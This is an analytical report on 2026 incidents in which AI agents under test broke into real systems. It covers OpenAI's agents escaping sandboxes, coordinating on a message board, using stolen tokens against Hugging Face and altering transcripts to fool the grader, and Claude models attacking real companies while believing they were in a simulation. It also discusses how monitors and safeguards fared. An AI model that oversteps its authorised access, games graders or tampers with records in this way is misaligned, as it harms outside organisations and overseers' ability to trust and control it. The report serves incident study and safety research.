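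The companies linked the break-in to OpenAI's test partly by luck. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's systems. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside account. They contacted Hugging Face again on 20 July so that it could replace the credentials, two of which it had already replaced during its response to the break-in. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes this as OpenAI filling in the part that Hugging Face could not.

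In its second account, a long technical timeline from late July, Hugging Face could say much more about the agents' motive. It had recovered some of their logs from the hijacked Modal application, including submissions to the evaluation, and OpenAI had also contributed. In the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to cheat by stealing the evaluation's solutions.

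That was only partly right. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, explains that most agents already had the correct flag by then. They had read the ExploitGym paper and expected the grader to reject a flag not obtained in the intended way. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, likewise concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. A command log shows that somebody copied a benchmark's files, but the reason was in transcripts that OpenAI held.

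Hugging Face also seems to have revised its timeline. In Schneier's copy, the names and files of the five customer datasets that the agents accessed "suggest a connection" to the two benchmarks, whereas in skybrian's copy the datasets contained the solutions.

### What people set up

The agents had instructions to hack. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement on the incident that the evaluation "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation using complex attack paths". OpenAI had also switched off the cyber classifiers and used versions of the models that were less likely to refuse. These choices are normal in a test of this kind, and they largely explain why the agents were attacking software at all.

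The exact instructions given to the agents would help explain why they attacked Hugging Face's software, but OpenAI left them out of its August report, as Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. ExploitGym comes with standard prompts, but testers can change them. Without OpenAI's version, readers cannot tell whether people told the agents to leave other systems alone or just assumed they would.

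The evidence on the impossible tasks is stronger. OpenAI found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%, but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents also joined the board more often when they had a larger reasoning budget, and OpenAI had given some of them a far larger budget than its customers can buy.

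An "unsolved" task is not necessarily impossible, and OpenAI did not set impossible tasks on purpose, but it had reason to expect that some would be. Wang and colleagues had published their warning in May, and two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, although the academic authors designed the benchmark.

OpenAI had also trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a reward for completing a task and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. This training began on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), a summary of a talk OpenAI gave on 5 August. Notes from earlier agents were still in Artifactory, where the new model could find them.

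Some of those rewards went to agents that had gone beyond their intended access. In one training task, an agent had to make a post on a practice social media site show a particular time, but the site had no way to set it. The agent found that its browser had more privileges than it should have, used them to take full control of the machine, changed the time and received the reward. In a later review, OpenAI found that this sort of probing, which nobody had asked for, became more common as training went on.

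The shared credential only partly explains what happened in July. OpenAI had given many sandboxes the same login for Artifactory, so agents could leave notes for each other without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, agents used that login to obtain an administrator's access. OpenAI had removed it from new work by 6 July, but two days later agents built another message board without it. The credential does help explain how agents first came to communicate, and so what the research model learned before the test.

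The decision of 27 June has attracted more attention, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treated it as the main news in the August report. Stopping the run that day would have ended the agents' control of Artifactory about a week sooner. But it might not have protected Hugging Face, because the break-in came from tests that OpenAI restarted after taking Artifactory offline, rebuilding it and fixing the flaw it knew about.

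OpenAI's bigger failure was never putting the warnings together. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using the message board, along with cases of forbidden internet access. The responders on 27 June also saw the board. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the response on 5 July were not aware of the board or its significance. They treated the problem as a compromised package service. After the repair, OpenAI again gave persistent agents difficult tasks and a shared service, and the agents found another way out within about a day.

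### What the agents chose

People set the objective, which was to pass the test, but agents picked the target and acted outside the scope that OpenAI intended. OpenAI did not instruct any agent to leave its sandbox, use strangers' login tokens or attack another company. Those steps came from the models' outputs.

Some of the agents also referred to that scope in their reasoning. In the excerpts OpenAI published, one agent described using a leaked token against Hugging Face as "potentially outside intended scope" and "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution. Another wrote that its task was to exploit the assigned target, "not external HF", and paused. A different agent then posted "GO" on the message board and set a six-minute deadline.

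Such reasoning does not always reflect what drove a model's actions, and OpenAI chose which excerpts to print. But the excerpts indicate that at least some of the agents had enough information to identify Hugging Face as an outside company and to question whether they had permission. This counts against the idea that the agents had simply mistaken it for part of the exercise, and makes it hard to blame the whole incident on a badly built test, even if the written instructions turn out to have been vague.

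The message board makes it harder to tell what any single agent chose. One agent found the login tokens, another worked out how to run commands, and others copied the methods. An agent that joined late found an attack already under way, with other agents handing out jobs. Some drifted far from their own tasks. One wrote, "Task originally exploit challenge; we've diverged into swarm/auxiliary." This is closer to a self-directed attack than anything in the GTG-1002 case, but together the agents were still trying to pass ExploitGym.

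The attack on Hugging Face didn't help the agents pass. They spent days on it to get around a check on how they had obtained their flags, but OpenAI's version of the grader had no such check.

Schneier asked why the US authorities were not charging OpenAI under the country's main anti-hacking law. He compared the case to another experiment that escaped the lab, the Morris worm, a self-copying program that a graduate student released in 1988. The comparison works for the duty to contain an experiment but less well for the individual steps of the intrusion, because the student wrote the worm's methods into its code, whereas OpenAI's agents worked out theirs during the test.

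### The warnings from ordinary tasks

The hacking instructions in ExploitGym may not fully explain the agents' misbehavior, because the events of May 2026 began with office work. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which it could not reach because it had no internet access. OpenAI reports that the agent tried and failed to make Artifactory fetch outside material, and wrote a file to Artifactory in the process.

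Four days later, another agent needed a protein database file it didn't have and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. On 13 May, an agent looking for the same file searched Hugging Face and used a login token that somebody had exposed there or elsewhere online. This agent had permission to use the web, so it had not escaped from anything, but the token belonged to a stranger.

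On 26 May, OpenAI's agents used six exposed Hugging Face tokens to create a repository and then set up an application on the site that relayed their web traffic. This unauthorised activity took place more than six weeks before the July break-in that Hugging Face disclosed. OpenAI has no evidence that the activity led to the break-in. It says the agents were running an unrelated research workload, but does not describe the task.

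So the tendency to get round blocks and the use of other people's credentials were not specific to hacking tests. In the spreadsheet, protein and social media tasks, as in the unsolved ExploitGym tasks, the intended way of finishing was missing or blocked, and the agents kept going.

But none of the May agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. ExploitGym added an instruction to exploit software, fewer refusals, very large reasoning budgets and a model trained for persistence. OpenAI has not separated their effects. It could do so by giving the research model impossible spreadsheet tasks under the same conditions and seeing how far it goes. OpenAI found many of its examples by searching old training runs after the incident, so they show that such behaviour happened in ordinary work but not how common it was.

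### How OpenAI's account changed

OpenAI's first post, on 21 July, gave few details. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that, within days, other AI executives were asking for more. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reported that Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, also wanted OpenAI to release the details for others to study. OpenAI promised a technical report and added two dated updates to the post in the meantime.

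| | 21 July post | 28 July update | 26 August report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased model | "Even more capable pre-release model" | Research prototype, never meant for release | Research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol; drove most of the attack |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | One of a "combination" of models | No new detail | Smaller part; repeated an exploit and copied some private data |
| Other services | None named | Four accounts on four services | Modal customer's application and an account on an unnamed service |
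| Earlier warnings | None mentioned | None mentioned | Events in May, alert on 27 June, outage on 4 July |

The change in the model's description matters because "pre-release" suggests a product on its way to customers. In the July update, OpenAI wrote that no models planned for upcoming release had been involved in exploiting Hugging Face. The August report adds that on 19 July, agents running a third model regained administrator access to Artifactory with material left over from the earlier attack. That model came from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next planned release, but had different later training. The July wording remained accurate because this third model attacked OpenAI's systems, not Hugging Face's.

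The number of other services depends on what one counts. In July, OpenAI reported that the agents had used one of the four accounts as a relay and another for storage, and had only read from the other two. The August report does not repeat the total and describes in detail only the Modal application and the account on the unnamed service, which appear to be the relay and the storage. Neither count includes the paste sites, screenshot tools and other public services that the agents used without breaking into an account. OpenAI also mentioned "a few accounts" that agents had accessed in other evaluations.

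OpenAI's first post also made its monitoring look better than it was. The post said that OpenAI's security team had discovered the activity internally, then credited Hugging Face with stopping the activity on Hugging Face's systems. The August report shows that OpenAI's alert came on 19 July, six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face and three days after Hugging Face had announced it. The alert concerned the agents' later attack on OpenAI itself. OpenAI did discover that attack internally, but it learned of the Hugging Face break-in from Hugging Face's announcement.

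OpenAI's explanation of the motive also shifted. In July, it wrote that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. In August, its technical report still described agents looking for solutions online, but the summary published the same day put more weight on fooling the grader. The two documents give different impressions of what the agents wanted from Hugging Face.

Many of these additions were embarrassing for OpenAI, which is some reason to trust them. The company dated its updates and left the original text in place, so readers can see what changed. It says it stopped all training and use of the research model on 25 July. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that the company also paused some other aspects of training for two weeks.

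### Would the deployed safeguards have detected it?

In the August report, OpenAI claims that the guardrails on its released products would have detected the incident as unsafe. This claim covers several safeguards, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The evidence is strongest for the cyber classifiers. When Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's default filters, the filters blocked every attempt. In 88.2% of cases, they stopped the agent before it had used a single tool, and in the rest it got no further than looking around. GPT-5.5 was not one of the models in the July incident, but the result makes it unlikely that an ordinary customer running the same test could have ended up inside Hugging Face.

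But the filters responded to the hacking that the test required. They would have blocked an agent that stayed in its sandbox and attacked only the practice target, so the result doesn't show that they can distinguish authorised attacks from unauthorised ones. They probably wouldn't have blocked the spreadsheet task in May, at least until the agent attacked Artifactory.

OpenAI also found that using its products' standard instructions and harness could reduce the models' tendency to compromise outside systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. It credits ChatGPT's harness in one passage and that of Codex, its coding product, in another. The result is evidence about preventing attacks, not detecting them, and OpenAI does not give the starting rate. If 1,000 out of 20,000 agents would otherwise have attacked an outside system, a hundredfold drop would leave ten. Even ten could still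 matter, because in July a single agent's discovery was enough to get many others started.

Codex also has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model checks risky actions before the agent takes them. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this mode would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. That is encouraging, since an early block might have stopped an agent before it had anything to share. But OpenAI only recommends the mode to customers, so some may not use it.

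OpenAI says that its current monitoring system, which reads a model's chain of thought, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI expanded this system after the incident and used what it had learned to make its monitoring techniques better at finding this kind of behaviour, so success on the same transcripts is a fairly easy test. A harder test would be a new type of misbehaviour that nobody had used to improve the monitor.

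Even if all these results hold up, they describe products. The break-in came from a research test that left out most of the safeguards, so the test had to rely on containment and monitoring.

Detection alone would not have been enough either. On 27 June, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders correctly traced it to ExploitGym and found the message board, but the run continued. Under OpenAI's new rules, teams that receive a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

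## What outside investigators could see of the Hugging Face intrusion

The best evidence about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face is in transcripts that OpenAI holds. In late July 2026, OpenAI let three outsiders read some of them. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that tests the capabilities and dangers of AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They published their report on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

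Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their agreement with the company did not cover checking its claims. But OpenAI used their findings in its report, and both teams worked from records that OpenAI had gathered. Where the two reports match, the evidence is therefore weaker than it would be from two separate investigations.

### The terms of access

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits, instead of the two days they had planned. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and a copy of the main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers.

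METR took no payment but accepted free computing credits. The investigators estimate that they used about $400,000 worth to have OpenAI's models analyse the data.

OpenAI could redact anything that was not already public, except the general scope and terms of the investigators' work. It allowed them to publish only 30 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though their private report to the company had used more than 100. The investigators paraphrased other passages, which readers can't check against the originals, and marked places where they were unsure what an agent had meant.

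The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether ExploitGym contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. The agreement left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also left out OpenAI's safeguards and response.

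The investigators state at the top of their report that, apart from the redactions they note, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. That is reassuring about the seven questions, but one of the noted redactions covers how OpenAI trained and used the main model, information that would matter a great deal to anyone asking where the behaviour came from.

### What the investigation added

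OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 of them communicated on the message board and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on the unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined it. The share was about 58% among all agents that used the board and under 4% among all those OpenAI launched. Most of the agents that didn't join never found the board, so their absence is little evidence of what they would have done.

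The investigators also described the agents' instructions, which OpenAI had left out of its own report. The agents were told to attack the practice target only through the specified flaw and warned that any other approach would fail. They therefore broke a written limit on their method, but the description doesn't show whether the instructions mentioned other companies' systems. The warning also makes the agents' fear of a strict grader easier to understand, since it appeared in their own instructions as well as in the ExploitGym paper.

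Many agents recognised that attacking Hugging Face was out of scope. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The investigators often found this recognition in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts. They found no agent that had concluded the attack was an intended part of the task. This is good evidence that such awareness was common, but the samples are too small to show how many of the 700 had it.

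These doubts rarely stopped the agents. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another asked the board for consent to email the owner of a restricted dataset, and a third vetoed the idea as social engineering. The third agent had found the stolen Hugging Face logins and uploaded the first malicious dataset. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none of them tried. Some reasoned that they had nobody to tell, but they did not look for a way to report the activity.

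The message board also makes it harder to tell who decided each step. One agent, which took over notes from the board's founder, sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to that agent. Some agents gave up their own chance of passing to gather information for the rest. A single transcript might therefore show an agent choosing to attack a server without showing where the idea came from.

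Early on 12 July, many of the agents' runs stopped at the same moment, including those of all eleven agents that the analysis had identified as the main coordinators. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, rather than the agents choosing to end the attack, but they do not know what that process was.

### What the agents wanted

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents cared more about the scorer than about test solutions, which OpenAI had first given as the motive. Part of their evidence comes from the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, from about 8 to 9 a.m. UTC on 11 July. An AI model read these agents' transcripts and tagged every reason it found for joining.

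| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---:|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the practice target | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

On this count, the scorer and the solutions are almost level. But when the model had to pick each agent's primary motive, it chose understanding the scorer for about 60% of agents and getting solutions or other agents' runs for about 30%. That split is uncertain, because an agent could have wanted another agent's run to see how the scorer had treated it. The investigators also did not have time to check the tags carefully.

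The sample also covers agents that joined an attack already under way, and the agents that started it may have had different reasons. The search for Hugging Face logins seems to have begun two days earlier, when the agent that founded the board noticed a restricted dataset of another model's attempts at CyberGym, the related benchmark, and thought it might contain something useful.

OpenAI's first account therefore seems partly right but incomplete. Many agents did seek solutions, but more of them seem to have focused mainly on the scorer. The investigators were less cautious when they spoke to the press. They told Forlini that learning how the scorer worked was "the main reason" for the attack, which is a firm claim to base on a 60% result from unchecked tags.

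### How more data changed the findings

On the first two visits, the investigators worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test how complete this set was, they randomly sampled messages from the board and tried to find the agent that wrote each one. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those. OpenAI searched again and found six, then ran a larger test, which suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

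Wijk and colleagues had asked for broader data on 3 August. OpenAI first chose to proceed with the existing data because collecting more would take time. After the larger test, it invited them back and supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, some of which they had already seen. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them and another six to a likely author. They estimate that the final set includes the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity, and a little over 90% of the activity itself. The rest is missing mostly because some transcripts end early or have gaps.

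The extra data corrected at least one basic misreading. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared all over the board, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, but it was the name of an agent, usually the one that handed out so many assignments. A report based only on the first set of data could have described how the agents coordinated and left out one of the main coordinators.

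The transcripts also did not give a time for each action. The investigators found moments when an agent had learned the time, for example from a website's reply, and estimated the times in between. To test this method, they hid known times and estimated them. In about 139,000 trials, the typical error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. But the worst was about nine hours off, and the test favoured stretches with many known times. The order of events is fairly reliable for the attack as a whole, but less so for claims about which agent did something first.

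The two reports still differ on some details. OpenAI dates the first message on the rebuilt board to 16:01 on 8 July. Wijk and colleagues put the first message on the main board at about 23:00, but say its founder made test entries about seven hours earlier. OpenAI may have counted a test entry as a message. Wijk and colleagues also mention an agent finding two working Hugging Face logins on 10 July, while OpenAI mentions 14.

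### Transcripts as evidence

Wijk and colleagues found that agents altered parts of the record of their own actions in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7%. These cases were small, obvious tests, and the agents' stated aim was to fool the automated scorer rather than people. The true number is probably higher, because the investigators' first search for deception missed these cases and a later search missed at least one they already knew about. The investigators also could not rule out subtler changes, though if there were any, they would have expected to see some cases between the obvious and the subtle.

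This seems to conflict with OpenAI's statement that none of the tampering it observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see", because the altered transcripts came from OpenAI. Its graders and monitors may read a different record, or OpenAI may have meant something narrower by "affected". Anyone who plans to rely on OpenAI's monitoring would want to know which.

An agent's summary of its own work is weak evidence, and in this case even the recorded result of a command could be false. A transcript therefore needs support from a record that the agent could not have changed. Some events have that support. For example, Hugging Face reported that it cut off the intruders on 13 July, and the transcripts show agents losing access at that time. The investigators relied on the two companies' timelines for what happened inside Hugging Face's systems.

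Any agent could post on the message board under any name, so the names needed checking too. On 13 July, one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it had not intended. The investigators were not confident that a name usually belonged to a single agent until they could match messages to transcripts.

### AI models as analysts

Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads and writes), and three people could not read them in six days. The investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading. It searched every transcript for twelve kinds of behaviour and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators did not have time to read much of what it found in several of those searches.

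Wijk and colleagues report that their analyst agents sometimes made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also tended to side with the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made it look harmless. The first analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, said the first might have made it sound too worrying, because other agents on the board had approved the change.

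This bias weakens the finding that agents seldom tried to deceive people, because a sympathetic analyst would tend to overlook such attempts. OpenAI also found little evidence of attempts to fool human reviewers, but it was studying the same agents' records. The finding that agents knew they were out of scope is more secure, because it goes against the bias and the published quotations support it. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not confident they would have noticed. Running another company's model over a sample of the same transcripts would have been a useful check.

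### The missing model

The investigators could not query the research model behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them that its own researchers could not use it either, because the company had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. This was a reasonable precaution, but it ruled out resampling, the most direct way to test an explanation of the model's behavior. In resampling, a researcher restarts a model from a point in a transcript, often with one detail changed, and sees whether it acts differently. For example, a researcher could have removed the other agents' messages or told the model that it could safely report a task as impossible.

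Without such tests, the explanation for the attack is plausible but unproven. Wijk and colleagues argue that agents looked for ways to cheat because some tasks were impossible, and that this led them to the package service and the message board. They cite an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that 30 to 40% of the targets can't be exploited through the intended flaw. That is higher than the 22% of tasks that OpenAI's models had never solved, possibly because models solved some of those tasks by another route. The transcripts can't show how many agents would have attacked Hugging Face if every task had been possible.

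### Was it independent?

OpenAI called the work an "independent investigation". Critics online objected that OpenAI had chosen the period, agreed the questions, supplied the data and kept the right to redact. One wanted a body more like the US board that investigates transport accidents, with full access and control over what it publishes. Others asked why the investigation excluded the agents' later takeover of part of OpenAI's network. Some argued that the investigators should have withdrawn when they could not study how the agents began to cooperate. The investigators saw only one transcript from before OpenAI wiped the first message board on 6 July, and in it the agent finds a board that other agents are already using.

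According to The Decoder, METR had proposed that investigations of serious incidents examine the motives behind the misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them. Its agreement with OpenAI covered the motives but not how training had produced them. OpenAI is therefore the only source on the role of training, where its own decisions matter most.

The investigators mainly answer that they disclosed what they had not examined. They also credit OpenAI with inviting them back twice and supplying data that changed their conclusions. OpenAI handed over the transcripts that revealed the tampering, which critics who call the exercise a cover-up have to explain.

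But Wijk and colleagues also admit in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage AI companies from letting outsiders in after the next incident. They write that this "impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their substantive claims but do not list the judgment calls, so readers cannot tell which passages would have been blunter if METR did not depend on companies for access.

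## Claude models that were told they had no internet access

Claude models broke into real organisations during tests in which the prompts told them they had no internet access. The tests came from Irregular, a security company that builds hacking exercises for AI developers. The internet connection was already open, which nobody involved had noticed, so the models didn't have to exploit a software flaw to reach the internet, as OpenAI's agents had to do from their sandboxes.

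Anthropic started looking for such cases on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It stopped its hacking tests that day and had identified three incidents by the next day. When Anthropic published its July report on the 30th, it had reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, added a fourth incident and changed the company's explanation of the first three.

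Anthropic attributes the misconfiguration, which left open a connection that should have been closed, to a misunderstanding with Irregular. The prompts also failed to specify which systems Claude could attack or where it could look for the flag.

### The break-ins

For one exercise, Irregular invented a company whose name nearly matched a real company's. The model had to find the name of a particular user of the invented company's chat application. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the practice target for about 1,800 actions without finding the name. It then came across the real company's website, downloaded all the users' email addresses, read chat histories and deleted someone's account. Claude also attacked the real company in three other runs of the test. The July report called this the most serious impact of the three incidents. It mentioned stolen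 credentials and several hundred rows of data, but not the deleted account.

In another exercise, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for staff at an invented company. The instructions called for a software package that did not exist on PyPI, the public site where most Python programmers get packages. The model decided to publish a malicious package under the missing name and wait for the company to install it. It needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and it spent most of the run trying to get one. At one point it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number.

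The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies that scan new packages for malware. One of the scanners leaked its credentials, and the model used them to get into that company's live database.

The third incident involved an internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. Its practice target shut down on schedule after 24 hours, before the model had finished. The model scanned roughly 9,000 addresses for a replacement, broke into a real company's systems, and eventually recognised the company's name and stopped. In its September report, Anthropic first wrote that the model got into several neighbouring systems, but corrected this to one the next day.

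Anthropic found the fourth incident in August, in a batch of transcripts that its first search had missed. The incident happened in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The model had disabled its own target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. It recognized that the task had become impossible and tried to quit, but an error in Anthropic's harness kept the run going. It tried to quit seven more times. During the run, it also got into a stranger's machine, gained administrator access and read one person's private information.

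Anthropic then widened its search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. This is somewhat reassuring, although the original search had also relied on an AI agent.

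OpenAI (2026) disclosed a similar case on 4 August, after hearing about it from Irregular. Its model had also been told, falsely, that it had no internet access, and the name of its invented target happened to match a real domain. The model exploited a basic weakness in the real website, then found credentials and used them to operate the site. OpenAI did not name the model or publish any of the model's reasoning.

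This sounds so much like the Opus 4.7 case that both may have come from the same exercise, though neither company says so. Opus 4.7 did find accounts on the real company's site with names like "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects other AI agents left them, but they could also have come from the other Opus 4.7 runs.

In the UK government's test, which OpenAI disclosed in the same post, the testers had turned the internet connection on deliberately.

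### How Anthropic's explanation changed

In July, Anthropic judged that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, and based this on what the models believed. The prompts had told the models that they were in a simulation, and their reasoning kept describing the systems they found as simulated. Anthropic concluded that the models had attacked real systems while falsely, but "arguably reasonably", believing they were simulated.

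The July report contained some evidence against this. Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Anthropic also said that going to such lengths was less than ideal behaviour, whatever the model believed.

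The right remedy depends on what the model believed. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* gives the example of a model that deletes the code monitoring it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive actions for a user's approval should be enough. If it meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter, and the developer would need something more robust and expensive.

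By the end of August, Anthropic had partly changed its initial position. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a failure of operational security and two alignment problems. One was motivated reasoning, in which the models may have interpreted the evidence in a way that let them continue. The other was a willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task.

In September, Anthropic withdrew its claim about the models' beliefs. It wrote that it should have avoided "such strong claims about what Claude believed" when its only evidence was Claude's own account. It now thought that the models had been reckless, and that their reasoning had favoured the view that they were in a simulation despite considerable evidence against it. But it did not conclude that they had secretly known they weren't in one. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

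Anthropic stands by the part of its July account about the setup, which said that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been cut off from the internet as intended.

### How resampling works

Anthropic reached its new view partly by resampling, which the outside investigators at OpenAI could not do because the company had deactivated the main model. The method works because what a language model writes next depends on the text in front of it and on some randomness. Anthropic's version goes roughly like this:

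1. Choose a moment in the transcript, such as the one just before Mythos 5 committed to publishing its package (action 67 of about 1,880), and remove everything after it.
2. Leave the remaining text alone to get a baseline, or change one thing. For example, a researcher can add a detail to the last tool output that makes the server look more real or more fake.
3. Let the model continue, either for one turn or for several. In the longer reruns, another Claude model makes up the replies to its commands, so no real server is involved.
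4. Repeat this many times, because the same text can lead to different choices.
5. Have an AI grader read each continuation and record whether the model took the action in question.
6. Compare how often it did so with and without the change.

If a model attacks only because it thinks the target is fake, evidence that the target is real should make it attack less often. If that evidence changes what the model writes about the target but not how often it attacks, its stated belief probably did not determine whether it attacked.

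### What Mythos 5 wrote and what it did

Anthropic first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise the real internet. It showed separate copies of the model each tool output from the run individually and asked whether the output came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% came from a real system. In its reasoning during the original run, the model had clearly treated only three outputs, or about 1%, as signs of a real system. It had treated 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%.

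This comparison probably exaggerates the model's bias. The copies were asked a direct question, while the model in the run was trying to find a flag. The copies also saw each output without the earlier context, which included Anthropic's false statement about the internet. A person who had read that statement would also have been slower to recognise the real internet. But that excuse is weaker after hundreds of actions on real email services and payment pages, and Mythos 5 never systematically tested whether any of it was real.

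Anthropic also stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model committed to its plan, nearly nine in ten of its answers acknowledged that they might. By action 250, only about 15% did, and by the time it published the package, around action 1,400, almost none did. Evidence that the model was on the real internet had been growing all that time, so if it had simply been weighing the evidence, that share should have risen.

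The share jumped back to about 40% late in the run, just after a compaction, which replaces earlier text with a shorter summary. This could mean that the model's own past reasoning had been keeping the share down, but an earlier compaction had no such effect.

Its answers also varied with who would supposedly read them. The model acknowledged possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as private, and 13% of the time otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. In 56% of those cases, it took back the admission and said the environment was certainly simulated, and in only 7% did it stop or scale back its actions. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When Anthropic asked why it was going ahead, it called the 5% "a lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

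The resampling results are harder to dismiss because they measure actions. At action 67, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 11% of reruns, and in 88% when evidence of a real system was added. But it acted outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, whether the added evidence pointed to a real system or a fake one, or no evidence was added. At action 58, before it had done anything harmful, it acted outside the sandbox in 74% to 89% of reruns, and the evidence again had no clear effect.

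This is a serious problem for the July account. If the model had attacked because it believed it was in a simulation, doubts about the simulation should have held it back. However, writing that a target might be real expresses only a fairly weak doubt. When Anthropic asked at the end of these reruns whether real people or systems might be affected, the model acknowledged it only 17% of the time after seeing evidence of a real system, compared with 10% at baseline, a difference within the margin of error. So the model may often have mentioned the possibility without giving it much weight.

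Anthropic then added a line to a tool output stating that the server was a live host on the public internet, not a copy on a practice range. In reruns with this line, Mythos 5 never uploaded the package by its original route, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to upload it. This counts against the idea that the model would have attacked anyone regardless of what it knew. But the model saw nothing that explicit in the original incident, and real servers do not usually carry such a statement.

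Reminding the model of the rules also worked, but the effect weakened as the model took more turns. Anthropic inserted a message telling the model that only the systems named in its task were in scope. The model stopped 90% of the time when this message was the last thing it had read, 55% when it had taken one turn since, and 40% when it had taken three. Without a reminder it never stopped. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model continues because it has already been continuing, and saw the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts.

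Instructions at the start of a test can still help. Mythos 5 had begun to work towards the attack by action 67, and an early instruction might have kept it from starting. But its run lasted for nearly 1,900 actions, and a rule that loses more than half its effect in three turns gives little protection unless something else enforces it.

Anthropic also used tools that try to translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where the model's reasoning explicitly called the environment simulated, the tools translated an internal signal as meaning the environment was real. The translations can contain made-up content, and Anthropic treats the result as weak evidence that the model had doubts it did not write down.

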